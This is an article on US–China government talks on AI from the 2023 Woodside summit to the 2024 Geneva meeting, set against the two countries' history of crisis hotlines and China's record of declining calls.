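# US–China government talks on AI since the 2023 Woodside summit, and their use as a crisis channel

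## Crisis channels between states, and those Washington and Beijing already had

In November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI). Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI systems, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed in 2025 and restarted in 2026. In September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. This is the closest the two governments have come to an emergency line for AI.

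Washington and Beijing already had emergency lines for other matters, the oldest dating from 1998. China has often declined to answer them, sometimes giving its reasons in public, and that record is the precedent for any AI channel.

### What a crisis channel does

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets two governments reach each other quickly in an emergency and expect an answer. A hotline is a crisis channel with a fixed technical link between named offices. The best known hotline connects Washington and Moscow. The United States proposed it in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. Miller (2024), in a history of hotlines, gives its aim as "quick, reliable, secure, accurate, and authoritative" contact at the highest level. According to an account kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), events could move too fast for normal consultation.

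The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963. In FAS's copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government promised to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver messages from the other head of government promptly to its own. An annex specified a telegraph line with a radio circuit in reserve and encoding machines at both ends. Messages from Moscow would be in Russian and those from Washington in English. Each side also had to name the agency responsible for getting messages through on time. The link remained a written one for decades. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* dates the satellite circuits to 1978 and the facsimile machines, which could carry maps, to 1986.

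The memorandum does not define an emergency or require anyone to reply. The expectation of a reply seems to have come from using the line. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow used it dozens of times, and suggests that this experience may have led US officials to expect a swift answer on any hotline.

An intergovernmental dialogue differs from a crisis channel because officials meet on a schedule to exchange views and have no duty to communicate between meetings, so the next session may be months away when something goes wrong. A notification agreement commits each government to tell the other about listed events, whether or not there is a crisis. In 2015, for example, the United States wanted one with China for ballistic missile launches, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). A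 crisis channel also has to handle events that are not on such a list.

### Six working parts

The 1963 agreement and two US–China arrangements from 2015, one for military crises and one for cybercrime, give a fair idea of what a crisis channel needs to work.

1. Contact points, meaning the named offices that send and receive messages for each government. Without them the caller begins an emergency by finding out whom to call.
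2. Triggers: an agreed kind or severity of event that calls for a message. The 1963 phrase "in time of emergency" left this to the leaders' judgement. The cyber arrangement was narrower and dealt with requests for help that had run into difficulty.
3. Agreed message content. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex to an earlier US–China memorandum, a request for a call should give the reason, the names and titles of both speakers, and a preferred and an alternative time. For cyber cases, the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) announced guidelines on what a request should contain and how soon the other side should respond.
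4. A link that works at any hour. This includes a fallback, such as the radio circuit of 1963 or the ordinary unsecured phone line that the 2015 military annex allows.
5. Staff who can assess a technical message and reach decision-makers. In 1963 prompt delivery to the head of government was enough, because one leader was writing to another. A message about malicious software needs somebody in between who understands it.
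6. An expectation of reply, with regular tests. The military annex asks for a written answer within 24 hours and a yearly review of all the calls that either side proposed.

Most of the failures in US–China crisis channels happened when staff could not get a decision or nobody answered. Both problems depend on how a government works and what it wants from the crisis, while a channel's offices, triggers, forms and cables can be settled through drafting and equipment.

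### The links in place by 2023

President Bill Clinton announced a plan for a presidential hotline in October 1997 (White House, *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin Joint Press Conference, 1997*, 1997). The two governments signed the agreement in Beijing on April 29, 1998 (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, *Executive Agreements Database*), and the presidents inaugurated the line in May. It had a wider purpose than the Moscow link. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) describes it as useful for consultation on "important global, regional and bilateral political, security and economic issues", with no mention of emergencies, though Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spoke of leaders communicating rapidly "whenever the need should arise".

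The maritime military consultations between the US Department of Defense and China's defence ministry date from January 19, 1998. They were a dialogue, although people sometimes count them among the hotlines. The Department of State's text of the *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings on particular concerns at sea. Both sides must consent to a special meeting, which they arrange through defence attachés or other diplomatic channels. The agreement aimed to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft, but it did not set up a phone line for the two militaries to use after one.

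The defence telephone link filled that gap ten years later. China's defence minister, Cao Gangchuan, confirmed agreement on it at a press conference with US Defense Secretary Robert Gates, according to a transcript held by the USC US-China Institute. The Pentagon announced the formal agreement on February 29, 2008. *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* (Patterson, 2008) reports that it followed years of talks. Gates made the first test call that April and used it to congratulate Cao's successor on his promotion, according to a Pentagon news story, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

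The September 2015 annex added video calls and most of the written procedure. In normal times, the side that wants a call should give 48 hours' notice. In a crisis it may ask without notice, and if the official it wants is unavailable, either side may propose somebody else. But the mechanism is voluntary, and the written answer due within 24 hours may be worded "positively or negatively", so a side can refuse a call and still follow the procedure.

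The fourth arrangement concerned cybercrime. During Xi's state visit in September 2015, the two governments set up a ministerial dialogue to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests about malicious cyber activity. As part of the dialogue, they promised a hotline for escalating issues that arose over those requests. By June 2016 they had settled the hotline's scope and procedures and planned a test before September, according to the *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016) in The World and Japan, a University of Tokyo document database. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records that in December the two governments welcomed the hotline's launch and promised to review its use routinely.

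On paper, this last hotline came closest to having all six parts. It had ministries in charge on both sides, a defined use, guidelines for the underlying requests, and a planned test. It was also the slowest by design, because it was to be used only after an ordinary request had run into problems.

### How the links performed

The leaders' line was a year old when US aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Jiang Zemin, China's president, refused to take Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. No defence telephone link existed yet, so the delay was in ordinary diplomacy and is weak evidence about hotlines, but it shows that China was willing to leave the other side waiting while an aircrew's fate was at stake.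 Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes in China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024) that China refuses and delays calls on purpose, to "demonstrate resolve" and to apply pressure that prevents accidental escalation.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On August 5 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures, saying she had disregarded China's "strong opposition and serious representations". China cancelled a talk between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime consultation meetings, and suspended cooperation in five civilian fields, including legal assistance in criminal matters.

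The defence telephone link was not on the list and formally stayed open. Freeman and McFarland report that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts during the visit. Under the 2015 annex, the two militaries were supposed to review each year's calls at the policy talks. Beijing had cancelled those talks, so Washington also lost the meeting at which it could have asked why nobody answered.

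The balloon case is the clearest of the series because both governments explained themselves within a week. On Saturday, February 4, 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off the American coast. Washington believed the balloon was spying, while Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a "secure call" between Austin and Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, according to the statement quoted by SCMP (the South China Morning Post), but China declined. The US complained that the two countries needed open lines "in order to responsibly manage the relationship", which CNN (2023) also reported. China's defence ministry replied on Thursday that the use of force had been irresponsible and "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue between the militaries (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). Nothing in the annex forbade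 China from declining the call. US officials had thought the link was meant for exactly this kind of event, while the Chinese ministry treated the call as a courtesy that Washington had forfeited.

Beijing restored several of the military channels at the Woodside summit in November 2023. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Isaac Kardon saw a familiar cycle in which China withholds defence contacts to show displeasure and then offers to restore them as a concession.

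China also suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States, though these were a dialogue and never a crisis channel. Senior officials met in Washington on November 6, 2023, for the first such talks in nearly five years. The American side pressed for measures to reduce strategic risks, and the Chinese side pressed for dialogue "on the basis of mutual respect". Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, records no specific result and no date for another round. The suspension came in July 2024, and China's foreign ministry gave continued US arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

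The defence telephone link has succeeded at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a military crisis before the US election.

### Why China leaves calls unanswered

One explanation is that many Chinese experts think a reliable hotline would make the United States bolder, because American ships and aircraft could operate closer to China knowing that a phone call would limit the damage. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in China Brief, says Chinese leaders are thinking particularly of surveillance flights near the coast. Beijing also prefers to argue about what it sees as the cause of the trouble, above all American conduct over Taiwan, and regards talk of crisis management as a way of avoiding that discussion.

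The other explanation, argued by Freeman and McFarland, is that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An official who spoke to them without waiting would risk a charge of foreign influence. In any case, the Pentagon calls the defence minister, who has little authority. Dong Jun, who held the post in 2024, had no seat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

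The two accounts are compatible, but better procedure could help only where officials are waiting for instructions, not where their silence is a tactic. Freeman and McFarland pass on a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only hotline on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without replying to it.

*Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* argues that China's use of hotlines is tactical, and infers that when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. The cases of 2020 and 2023 fit, since China took the call when it feared an American attack and refused it after its balloon had been shot down. China also keeps at least six hotlines on its disputed border with India, where local commanders can speak at once. Still, I don't think a defence ministry should rely on this inference. Unofficial contacts between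 retired officers and experts had carried Chinese worries to the Pentagon before the 2020 call, so the hotline was not the only channel involved. A caller who gets no answer also cannot tell whether China's leaders are unworried or still undecided.

In all of these incidents, both governments at least knew whose aircraft or balloon it was. If an AI system attacks a state's networks, that state may not know who built the system or whether anyone ordered the attack, and the government on whose territory the system runs may not know either. This is the case for a separate type of message that a government could use to quickly tell the other side where the system came from and whether anyone meant it to act as it did, or to ask the other side those questions.

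## The Woodside summit of November 2023

Biden and Xi met for four hours on November 15, 2023, at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, while leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) gathered in nearby San Francisco. It was their first conversation in a year. The Americans mainly wanted help against fentanyl and the return of the military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022. AI seems to have been added to the agenda late, and the two presidents agreed only that their governments would talk about it.

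### How AI reached the agenda

The balloon affair of February 2023 had set relations back, and officials spent much of the year repairing them. In the eight months before Woodside, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, three times. Three US cabinet secretaries went to Beijing, and China sent its vice-president, its foreign minister and a vice-premier to the United States. US officials gave reporters this tally on November 9, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing the President's Upcoming Bilateral Engagement* (2023). They also said the two governments had begun working-level consultations on arms control, maritime issues, and macroeconomics and debt, but mentioned none on AI.

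A Reuters journalist on the call asked whether AI, fentanyl and detained Americans would come up at the summit, and an official said it was "possible" that all three would. The officials raised crisis communication themselves, saying they had pressed for military channels in nearly every conversation with Beijing and that the balloon had shown how hard it was to reach senior people there. The United States therefore came to the summit wanting a better crisis line and, less urgently, a discussion of AI, but the officials did not connect the two.

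China had meanwhile become more willing to discuss AI abroad. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October, and a Chinese delegation attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks on AI* (2023) took the visit as a sign that China wanted to engage. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Semafor that Washington had proposed talks on military AI several times and "gotten burned", because its diplomats felt that the Chinese side was not serious.

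### The pledge that did not appear

On Saturday, November 11, the South China Morning Post raised expectations much higher. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources and reported that the presidents were about to promise a ban on AI in weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Business Insider repeated the story, writing that the two men were "set to sign a deal".

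When a reporter asked Sullivan about the story on Monday, he said that AI would be part of the discussion but that he could not confirm the report and was "not exactly sure where it came from", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023). Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). The China analyst Bill Bishop wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA* (2023) that a pledge would leave him "shocked" and that he had heard of a possible working group instead. Semafor's own sources also expected a formal channel for talks, which proved roughly correct.

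The summit produced no pledge on autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, and neither government's account of it mentions either subject. The New York Times, as quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, reported that the two sides had set up no formal discussions on the nuclear question and that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang about it. Some coverage still read a military purpose into the outcome. Asia Times reported that the leaders had agreed to talks on AI in "sensitive military areas", but the American account contains no equivalent wording.

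The drone half of the reported pledge was unlikely. Both countries had fielded autonomous drones for some time, and Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution doubted that either would give them up. China also defines an autonomous weapon narrowly, as one that has no human oversight and cannot be switched off, so it could have supported a "ban" that exempted most real systems. The nuclear half was more likely. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control. The newspaper's sources may have described this American hope as though China had already accepted it.

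The United States had just found that other countries were reluctant too. In February 2023, its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of voluntary norms, had included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. By November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but the clause was gone. Two days before Woodside, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said the United States had removed it so that it would not become a "stumbling block".

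Lawfare gives three reasons why China held back. The two governments had barely discussed military AI with each other. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 nuclear policy review, to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions, so it had nothing new to offer in return for the same promise from China. Beijing may also have valued the idea less because its rival proposed it. The first reason fits Sheehan's account of failed approaches, but the other two are guesses about Chinese thinking. In June 2024, a senior US official was still saying that Beijing did not accept the American position (The Washington Times, 2024). The two governments agreed on the wording on human control in Lima that November.

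### Two accounts of one agreement

Selina Wang (2023) noted in *Biden-Xi summit*, for ABC News, that the presidents issued no joint statement. Any account of what they agreed on AI therefore has to rely on readouts, which are each government's own published summaries of a meeting, not signed by the other side.

The American account is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), from that evening, supplements it. The Chinese sources are the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) and the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023), a list of results that Wang gave to the press.

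| Text | The commitment | The subject | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US readout | The leaders "affirmed the need" to act "through U.S.-China government talks" | "the risks of advanced AI systems" and AI safety | A paragraph of its own, after military contact |
| Biden's press conference | "we're going to get our experts together" | "risk and safety issues" | Last of three announcements |
| Chinese readout | The presidents agreed to promote dialogue and cooperation, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" | AI | Beside the counternarcotics working group |
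| Wang Yi's list | They "agreed to establish government talks" | AI | Under "global governance", after climate |

The White House was more exact about the subject, so American officials could go into a first meeting expecting to discuss dangerous systems. The Chinese readout does not link AI to risk at all. It lists AI with climate change as an emerging area of common interest, and later among fields for cooperation that include law enforcement and science. It also reports an offer by Biden to strengthen cooperation on AI, which does not appear in the American version. Chinese officials could therefore arrive in good faith expecting to talk about cooperation instead.

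The Chinese account was clearer than the American one about the decision to hold talks. The American sentence, read strictly, affirms a need and names talks as the way to meet it, whereas Wang Yi told the press that the presidents had agreed to establish them. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only that agreement. Sheehan, in his part of the commentary by Huang and colleagues, judged the Chinese statement "more vague", which is fair for the subject of the talks but less so for the commitment to hold them.

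Neither government set an agenda for the talks, named a lead agency, or specified the participants' rank. Neither indicated whether the talks would happen once or regularly, and neither mentioned emergencies.

The US readout ends with a list of ten fields for continuing working-level consultations, from finance and arms control to agriculture and disability issues, but AI is not among them. The omission may mean only that most of the listed consultations already existed. AI is also missing from Wang Yi's similar list, where that explanation is less convincing because the list covers consultations that the two sides would "advance or launch". The arrangement for fentanyl was firmer, with a working group for "ongoing communication and law enforcement coordination", whereas "talks" on AI could mean a single meeting.

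### The military channels and Biden's phone

Both governments were much more specific about military communication than about AI. They named the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the maritime consultation meetings and telephone calls between theatre commanders, along with high-level military communication in general. China had cancelled the first three by name in August 2022, so the negotiators could reuse those names, but there was no earlier AI body to restore.

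The military channels did not start working at once. Sarah Beran, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council, told reporters that the armed forces had needed "a signal from the very top". She warned that the US defence secretary would have to wait for his call because China had no defence minister at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023). In late January, the White House spokesman John Kirby said that military communication had resumed, as LatestLY's *US and Chinese Officials Hold Over 12-Hour Meet in Bangkok* (2024) reported.

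Isaac Kardon of Carnegie wrote that none of the channels was new, and that expecting the Chinese military to answer in a crisis was "a heroic assumption, given past practice". The Chinese text gives his doubts some support. It says contact would resume "on the basis of equality and respect", a condition that the White House left out. That condition would let China's defence ministry refuse a call on much the same grounds as it did after the balloon.

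Biden told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that either could "pick up the phone, call directly, and we'd be heard immediately". Later in the press conference he said that Xi had raised the idea and that it covered "any concern about anything between our nations or happening in our region", which would presumably include an AI emergency. This was the closest that anything said at Woodside came to an AI crisis channel, because each leader could expect the other to answer.

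But this was only Biden's spoken account. The American readout mentions open lines of communication only in general terms, and the Chinese one adds that the presidents would continue their regular contact. In 1999, Jiang Zemin had kept Clinton waiting despite the leaders' line. Two presidents on the phone also could not find out for themselves what an AI system had done and whether it was still running, and nobody at Woodside assigned that job.

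### What each side wanted

Washington saw AI mostly as a risk to manage. Biden hoped that the experts would work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable". He does not appear to have pressed the issue hard, since by Beran's account he "just very briefly touched on AI" as a transformative technology.

Beijing had an interest in the risks too, despite the wording of its readout. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, told Semafor that China wanted to work with all parties on the dangers of military AI. But he was describing cooperation in general, and China was wary of American leadership on the subject. Tong Zhao told Breaking Defense that Chinese diplomacy still aimed at "rivaling and counterbalancing US efforts" to set standards, especially for military uses. He added that China often resisted endorsing "responsible" practices because it considered the word politically loaded.

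China's main grievance was the recently updated US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. Xi told Biden that the controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and amounted to containment. Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Semafor quoted Bishop as writing that Beijing wanted an AI working group so that it could "complain about tech controls".

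Both governments listed export controls among their other consultations, so that argument formally belonged elsewhere. But the American list mentioned only "export control enforcement", which is narrower than whether the rules should exist. The most advanced AI systems depend on the restricted chips, so Chinese officials had an obvious reason to raise the subject in any meeting about AI. The Woodside wording contained no agreed agenda that the Americans could use to keep it out.

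Early assessments were lukewarm. Sheehan called the AI talks "a modest deliverable". Chalfant (2023), in *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*, thought the summit as a whole had met modest expectations, but that it was too early to tell whether the dialogue would help.

Sheehan also advised the American side to first try to learn how China regulated AI and exchange good practice, and to leave binding agreements for later. He reasoned that domestic rules in both countries would do more to make AI systems safe than a bilateral agreement. This was sensible for a first meeting, and less likely to fail than a negotiation. But it would not have produced a crisis channel. An American official who knows China's rules for releasing a model may still not know whom to call when a model that appears to come from China is attacking a network.

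### Six months to a first meeting

Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed the AI talks again in Bangkok on January 26 and 27, 2024. They met for more than 12 hours, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024). CGTN's *China, U.S. agree to boost cooperation in anti-drug, AI* (2024) reported that the first meeting of an "intergovernmental dialogue mechanism" on AI would take place in the spring. The word "mechanism" suggested more than one session, which the two governments had not promised at Woodside.

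The AI talks still had no date. The counternarcotics group was due to start on January 30, 2024, according to The Diplomat's *US National Security Advisor, China's Top Foreign Policy Official Met in Thailand* (2024). Biden and Xi discussed the AI talks and other issues from the Woodside summit by phone on April 2. At the end of that month, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced on a visit to Beijing that the first meeting would take place within weeks. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, a day short of six months after the summit.

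That is slow by the standards of these two governments. The counternarcotics group took eleven weeks. The US–China cybercrime dialogue, agreed in September 2015, first met before the end of that year. Washington and Moscow took about six months to agree on their entire hotline.

Neither government seems to have explained the wait in public. Bad relations and Taiwan's election in January 2024 cannot account for much of it, because military communication and the drugs group went ahead in the same weeks. The more likely causes are specific to AI. Police and justice ministries handled drugs and cybercrime, and they already had counterparts on the other side. The AI talks had no such ministry in charge and no agreed subject, and the known steps towards a date were all taken by the presidents, by Sullivan and Wang, or during Blinken's visit. This explanation is inferred from the order of events,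 and the private exchanges between those meetings may have mattered more.

It was unclear who would be in charge on the Chinese side. Sheehan had warned in November that ministries were pushing different approaches and that the leadership had sent mixed messages about which ministry would lead abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote most of the domestic rules and was the lead author of Xi's governance initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley. Both went to Geneva, along with four other Chinese bodies, including the foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

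## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

On May 14, 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the AI talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on at Woodside. They compared views on the dangers of AI, and each side complained about the other's conduct. They issued no joint statement and announced no mechanism for staying in touch. In August the two governments discussed a second round, which never took place.

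### What Washington ruled out in advance

Before the meeting, the White House said the two sides would exchange views on how each understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes an official who told reporters on Friday, May 10, that the talks would deal with risk and safety and would not aim at "any particular deliverables". In NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024), an official said the two sides were meeting because intense competition called for intense diplomacy to "reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", particularly over AI.

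A meeting can serve that purpose by teaching each side how the other thinks about AI, but it can't correct a misreading while an incident is still going on.

According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, the officials also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research, and said that American technology protection policies, which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". They planned to complain that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and national security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. When a reporter asked whether nuclear weapons would take priority, an official expected "a discussion of the full range of risks" and would not elaborate.

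China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers and proposed that the two countries consider joint research and development projects. Washington had excluded both subjects from the talks. Neither government's readout mentions the joint research proposal, but the proposal is consistent with China's account of Woodside, which had described AI as a field for cooperation. The risks of AI were therefore the only subject that both delegations had come prepared to discuss, and they mattered much more to the Americans.

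### The delegations

The Chinese readout lists three co-chairs, two of them American. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which published the full text with a translation, gives the co-chairs' titles and the bodies represented on each side. The White House list matches the Chinese one.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
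| Foreign policy bodies | White House (National Security Council), Department of State | Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Other bodies | Department of Commerce | The science and technology ministry; the industry and information technology ministry; the Cyberspace Administration; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning |

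Journalists disagreed about how senior the envoys were. The Associated Press's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) called them "high-level envoys", while Breaking Defense called the American leaders "mid-tier" and noted that Center did not hold ambassadorial rank. The second description seems more accurate. Officials of this rank could explain their governments' positions and report ideas back, but they would have needed approval from their superiors to set up an emergency line.

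Neither list names a defence ministry. Breaking Defense reported that the officials who briefed the press had not said whether the Pentagon or its Chinese counterpart would attend. A defence official may still have sat in with another body's delegation, since the lists name only institutions and the delegation leaders. But no military office was a declared participant, so the talks offered no obvious military contact point. If an AI-guided drone had fired on a ship the following week, the two governments would have had to use the defence telephone link or a call between theatre commanders, which China had a record of refusing or cancelling.

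When China cut military contacts in August 2022, it also suspended civilian cooperation, so having the foreign ministry run the AI talks would not necessarily have kept them going if Beijing cut military contacts again.

The lists also include no police, justice or intelligence agency, although these are the bodies most likely to trace a cyberattack. The Chinese delegation did include the internet regulator and the industry ministry, which could presumably have asked a Chinese company about a system it had built. The American list had no obvious equivalent, except perhaps the Department of Commerce. China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include more senior officials and more agencies, including the defence departments.

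### Two readouts

The White House published its account as a statement by Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson. Yang Tao's department posted the Chinese account on its WeChat page. The wording of the Chinese account used below comes from an English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

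| Matter | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to "AI safety and risk management" | "the risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern" |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| International rules | More "global consensus" on the American principles, with no mention of the United Nations | The United Nations as "the main channel", leading to a global framework and standards |
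| Complaint | "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | "U.S. restrictions and repression on China in the field of AI" |
| Afterwards | The United States affirms the need for "open lines of communication" | Both sides reaffirm their commitment to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The shared ground was small, but it had grown since Woodside. China's readout of the summit did not connect AI with risk. Its readout of the Geneva meeting, six months later, puts risk first among the subjects discussed and reports that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in the technology.

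Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. It mentions China's digital surveillance system, which uses AI, as background. The briefing on May 10 suggests that the American complaint also covered military and national security uses. China's protest was easier to interpret, because Beijing had objected for some time to American limits on chip exports and, since August 2023, on investment in Chinese AI companies.

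The disagreement over the United Nations concerned who would write the rules. Keaten and Chan thought that a leading role for the UN could "sideline the U.S." According to China-US Focus, China favored a UN role to prevent American companies or the US government from dominating the subject, and to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. The United States put most of its effort into the G7 group of rich democracies, which excludes China. But the American readout also stressed AI's benefits for developing countries, so the two governments were partly competing for the same audience.

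The phrase "open lines of communication" in the American text comes closest to describing a crisis channel. But only the United States affirms the need for them in that text, and the Chinese text has no equivalent. The White House had attributed the Woodside statement about AI talks to both leaders, so the narrower wording was probably deliberate. The Chinese readout calls the session the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implied that others would follow. Neither text gives a date for the next meeting, an office to contact in the meantime, or a kind of event that either side should report.

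### What participants remember

Center gave his account in September 2026, in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He said the delegations had met to "try and frame an agenda". According to him, the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese officials were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and followed their usual diplomatic playbook.

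Four people who attended gave similar accounts to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about AI escaping human control as academic and quickly turned to export controls. These high hopes do not fit well with the May 10 briefing. Officials may have kept public expectations below their private ones, or disappointment may have led attendees to remember the earlier mood as more hopeful than it was.

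The newspaper also writes that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed convinced at Woodside that a channel was needed, "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies". It does not attribute the phrase to anyone, and no official text from Woodside or Geneva mentions emergencies. Center remembers the mandate as a dialogue about AI safety and possible cooperation on some of the risks. Neither the readouts nor these recollections mention anyone proposing a red phone in Geneva, though some American officials may have hoped for one.

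Former American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegation was dismissive. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less focused than Americans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Loss of control therefore seemed "a bit abstract" to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI. He also said they naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claimed. Center, too, thinks the Chinese side chose not to take the risks seriously.

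Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a commentary published a few months after the meeting, gives Sullivan some support. It reports that many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the risks as abstract or distant, while export controls were already doing concrete harm to China's AI industry. Many also suspected that the American approach was a way to lock China into second place. Remler's evidence is weaker here. He cites what the heads of Chinese AI laboratories said in 2026 about their shortage of computing power and about Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Their remarks are a poor guide to what ministry officials believed two years earlier.

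Both explanations can be partly true, since an official who thinks a danger is remote has little reason to use a rare meeting to discuss it when he also has a grievance to raise. But they imply different responses. If Chinese officials did find the danger abstract, a demonstration or a real accident might change their minds. If they were bargaining, better evidence would achieve less, because they would still want something in return for engaging on the issue.

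All the participants named here are American, and they spoke about two years later, when Washington was again deciding how to talk to Beijing about AI. Their accounts of what the Chinese side raised are credible because the Chinese readout confirms the protest over restrictions, but no such confirmation exists for their accounts of Chinese motives.

### Whether experts faced politicians

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) offer a different explanation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. They write that the Geneva meeting "focused on AI military applications" and was a "mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. They say the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result.

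The official lists do not show that contrast. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, economic planning, internet regulation or industry, and two of those, the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, had been the main candidates to represent China on AI abroad. Two of the three American bodies were the White House and the State Department. The third, the Department of Commerce, runs the export controls that Beijing was complaining about. Chhabra and Center were specialists in emerging technology policy, but not technical experts who test or build AI systems.

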